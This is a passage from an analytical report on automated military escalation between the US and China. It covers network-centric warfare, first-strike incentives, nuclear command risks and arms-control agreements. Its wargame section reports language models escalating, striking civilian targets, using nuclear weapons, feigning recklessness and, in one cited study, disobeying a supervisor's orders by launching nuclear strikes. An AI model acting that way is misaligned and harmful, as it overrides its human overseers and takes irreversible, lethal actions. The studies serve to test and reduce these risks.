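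No one wanted a crash, and each program followed a rule that had seemed reasonable by itself. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can produce a result that none of their owners chose, but much weaker evidence of how likely this is in war.

Some of the differences between markets and war make war more dangerous. The slide in futures stopped after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Two opposing navies have no shared authority that can pause them both, and their losses can't be reversed. Falling prices also attract buyers, whereas damage to a fleet may invite another attack. Trading programs interact every day, so their engineers can learn from small failures, but rival military systems may interact at full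 intensity for the first time in a crisis.

Other differences make war slower. A missile flying at 300 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres, so in the example, people might have time to destroy Red's missile and call off any further attack. The comparison works best for jamming and cyberattacks, which can take effect almost instantly, and for fleets very close together. It is least useful for moving an army, which takes days however quickly software issues the orders.

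### Multi-Domain Precision Warfare

China is developing a counterpart to JADC2. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) calls Multi-Domain Precision Warfare the "core operational concept" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). PLA writers began discussing it in 2021. A network would link forces from every domain under a centralised command, with AI processing large amounts of data so that commanders could decide quickly. They would then look for weak points in the US military's system and attack them with the most suitable forces. SpaceNews noted that the concept mirrors earlier Pentagon strategies.

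The American network is a main target. An earlier edition of the Pentagon report, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), found that the PLA increasingly sees war as a contest between "opposing operational systems". PLA writings call the resulting approach "systems destruction warfare". For example, the PLA might cut the links that send targets to 20 rocket batteries instead of destroying the batteries. According to the Department of War, texts linked to the PLA recommend using cyber operations early in a conflict to weaken an enemy's command networks, weapons and support. The first targets would probably include US command and supply centres.

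China describes its strategy as "active defence" and says it attacks only after an enemy has attacked. However, *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that China's Academy of Military Science published in English in 2005, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. In this view, if another country violates China's sovereignty, China may fire first on the battlefield and still be defending itself. The Pentagon also reads active defence as allowing pre-emptive attacks at the operational and tactical levels.

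The textbook is old, and the Pentagon is describing its main rival. The Pentagon's report also mentions PLA writings on "war control", which call for avoiding war when possible and managing its pace and scale if it comes. These writings could restrain a Chinese commander, but they could also make one overconfident that a limited attack will stay limited. The Pentagon sees signs in recent texts that the PLA is becoming more comfortable with escalation.

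### The pressure to strike first

A force that depends on its network has more to lose by waiting if its opponent plans to attack that network first. Let F be the force's expected loss if it starts the war, and S its expected loss if the opponent does. If the force waits, the opponent attacks with probability p. Striking first gives the lower expected loss only if p is greater than F/S.

Suppose F is 40 and S is 100. S is high because losing the network would leave most units unable to find targets. The force does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. If its units can fight well without the network, S might be only 50, and the threshold rises to 80%. With either threshold, an estimate of 15% in the jamming example would favour waiting, but the badly trained software's estimate of 95% would favour striking first.

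Each side also has to consider the other's calculation. If Red knows that Blue's threshold is 40%, Red has more reason to fear an attack and is more likely to strike, which gives Blue more reason to fear an attack too. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described this as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Leaders also care about allies, the law and the deaths a war would cause, so most would not start one because of this calculation alone. But the calculation shows why a fragile network is dangerous even if it works perfectly in peacetime.

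The United States and China might not feel this pressure equally. The PLA has its own fibre-optic cables across mainland China, which jamming does not affect, while US forces in the western Pacific rely heavily on satellites and radio. In a war over Taiwan, the United States could therefore have more to lose by waiting. China would face more of this pressure if its ships operated far from home.

### What simulated crises show

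RAND, a US research organisation, tested the idea in a wargame and published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented governments in an imagined East Asian crisis with widespread autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players did not intend. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals meant to calm a crisis. But this was a single game in which people imagined how future systems would behave, so it suggests how a flash war might happen but not how often one would.

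Language models later made it possible to repeat such games many times. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, starting with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant early escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear attack. Those models are now mainly of historical interest. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

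Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets models attack by running 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so a military's choice of model also affects its legal risk. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from an average of 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

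*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed games about nuclear escalation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, and the scenario set a deadline in the other 12.

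| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. When a player took a nuclear action, including a threat, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. In roughly 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing.

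GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games but every time in games with a deadline. Its restraint in the open-ended games let other models take territory from it. Late in the deadline games, GPT-5.2 surprised opponents who had come to expect restraint. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time frame as well as the scenario, because a model that looks safe without a deadline may not be safe with one.

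The games also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more severe one and notified only that player. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action and an accident replaced it with all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. Opponents could not tell whether an action was accidental, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents by appearing more reckless than they were.

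However, two automated sides did not always escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. In the earlier model's terms, *ab* stayed low because both players responded mildly to threats. When Claude played against itself, it used nuclear weapons by turn 4.

These results are weak evidence about military systems in use. The models in the games played presidents, whereas a missile-defence computer follows narrow rules and the Maven Smart System proposes targets for a person to approve. Payne's prompts also encouraged boldness. In one scenario, they told the model that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this when it escalated. The games rewarded territory, and no real people could die. Each deadline was a number of turns after which a loss became final, so the games tested how models responded to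 impending defeat, not how they reacted within seconds. Because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the story.

Payne's games also had no human players to compare with the models, though he cites a 2024 study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. The simulations are most useful for finding tendencies that a military should test for in its own system, with its own instructions and operators, but they cannot show how likely a war is.

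### The nuclear link

One of JADC2's five lines of effort is integration with nuclear command and control. If a radar reports an incoming missile, better connections could help a president by letting data from satellites and ships quickly confirm the report or show that it is wrong.

Checking one warning system against another works only if their errors are independent. Suppose two systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will raise one on the same day about once every million days, or 2,700 years. If a tenth of each system's false alarms come from faults in a shared network, this will happen about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years. An officer who sees the two systems agree might therefore trust them far too much.

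In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the US and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found no sign of missiles and ended the alert within minutes. That check would have been useless if the stations had got their data from the same computers.

Attacks on conventional command systems could also spread to nuclear ones. An intruder who enters a conventional command network might find a route to nuclear communications. The intruder might want only to delay supplies for Taiwan, but Washington could not be sure of that. Satellites create the same problem without any hacking, because some that warn of a nuclear attack also help defend against conventional missiles. If China blinded one to protect its conventional missiles from interception, the United States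 might think a nuclear strike was coming. China faces a similar risk because its Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, and a US attack on the command system for the conventional ones might also damage the system for the nuclear ones.

Engineers can reduce these risks with links that carry data in only one direction. Nuclear warning sensors could then send tracks to a conventional headquarters, but the headquarters could not send data back into the nuclear system. Some useful information would be lost this way, but for decisions about nuclear weapons that loss seems worth accepting, especially if officers can still get the information by telephone.

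### What governments have promised

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In October 2024, a national security memorandum barred using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. China had resisted making its own public commitment.

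That changed on 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that neither country had been about to hand such control to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

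The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. If software mistakes a satellite fault for 200 missiles and leaves a president six minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision. The American promise of 2022 was better in this respect because it also covered the actions that inform the president.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Washington in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

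After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

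Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human. A flash war could start with minor actions, such as switching on a radar or jamming a drone. An agreement limited to major operations might therefore allow most of the automatic exchanges that lead up to them.

### Hotlines, limits, delays and tests

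A hotline could keep a 20-second exchange from becoming a war, though it is too slow to stop the exchange. After the first missile, Blue could tell Red that its drone had malfunctioned and that it would not fire again. The message could be false, so Blue might support it by moving its ships away. The new channel for AI incidents would be more useful if both sides agreed on standard messages beforehand and staffed it day and night.

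A crisis channel also helps only if the other side answers. China suspended military contacts in August 2022, and its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) welcomed the restoration of contacts later that year but expected it to reduce only a small part of the risk. According to the Department of War, in late 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and ignored the Joint Chiefs chairman's request for a call. The department thinks China uses such contacts to reward or punish American behaviour. A channel run by lower-ranking officers might be less tempting to suspend, because answering it would carry little political meaning.

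Agreed limits could prevent some exchanges from starting. For example, the two navies could keep armed drones at least 50 kilometres from each other's ships, which both could check by radar. A limit on software would be much harder to check. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure a Soviet missile's neutrons to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable physical test for AI. Inspectors also would not know whether a crew had changed a ship's software after they inspected it. The paper therefore considers confidence-building measures, in which governments reduce risk by being open about their activities without necessarily agreeing to limits.

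Formal limits on autonomous weapons are advancing slowly at the UN. On 21 November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on rules for these weapons by 2028. A diplomat said military powers had imposed many obstacles (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The 128 states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

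Definitions could weaken the result further. Breaking Defense reported that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. That definition would exclude almost every system a military is likely to want. The rules might also leave out command software such as Maven, as the Pentagon's own directive does.

A military can add deliberate delays without a treaty. It could let software shoot down an incoming missile at once but require a person to approve any attack on the ship that fired it. In the example, Red's software would then have to get an officer's approval before attacking the jammer, and the exchange would pause at jamming. If the jamming were part of a real attack, though, the delay would give the attacker more time while Red's radar is blinded. Waiting is less dangerous if Red has a second radar or an aircraft nearby.

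Restraint by one side can be enough to wind down a conflict. If Blue lowers its response factor from 1.2 to 0.8 and Red stays at 1.2, the product *ab* is 0.96 and the conflict slowly dies down. But if Red notices and raises its factor to 1.5, *ab* is 1.2 and the conflict grows again. GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games illustrate the same danger. Separating defence from retaliation is safer than responding mildly across the board, because Blue can still stop every missile it sees.

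Testing can reveal bad response rules before a crisis. Engineers could run a system against thousands of simulated opponents, with jamming, accidents and deadlines, and look for combinations that escalate. But they cannot test it against the opponent's real software, which is secret. If both sides update their software monthly, a year's versions form 144 possible pairs, and neither side can test any of them. Good test results therefore support allowing some automatic responses, but do little to justify removing the delay before an attack.

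### Whether better information calms a crisis

Advocates of JADC2 can reply that ignorance has often made crises worse. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a few, which weakened the case for a hurried response. Shared sensors could provide similar reassurance within minutes. If Red can see that Blue's missile launchers have not moved and its aircraft are still parked, Red has good reason to treat a stray drone as an accident. An aircraft that detects a missile earlier also gives people more time to decide.

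Software might also stay accurate when people panic. The US Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown found that the ship's computer data correctly showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending toward them. These are serious arguments for automating more of the sensing, even for someone who opposes automating the response.

The effect of information on escalation depends on what it reveals. Knowing that an opponent is not preparing to attack makes waiting safer, but knowing exactly where its launchers are makes a first strike easier. The same satellite picture can do both. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024, which could reassure Beijing that no invasion fleet was coming or help it find American aircraft carriers.

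Better sensors are more likely to calm a crisis if both sides' forces could survive a first attack. When small, scattered units can fight without a central headquarters, an opponent gains less by destroying the network, and the units' own government has less reason to hurry. The Pentagon already wants such units so that it can keep fighting when its communications are jammed. They may be just as valuable for giving a president time to find out whether a war has really begun.
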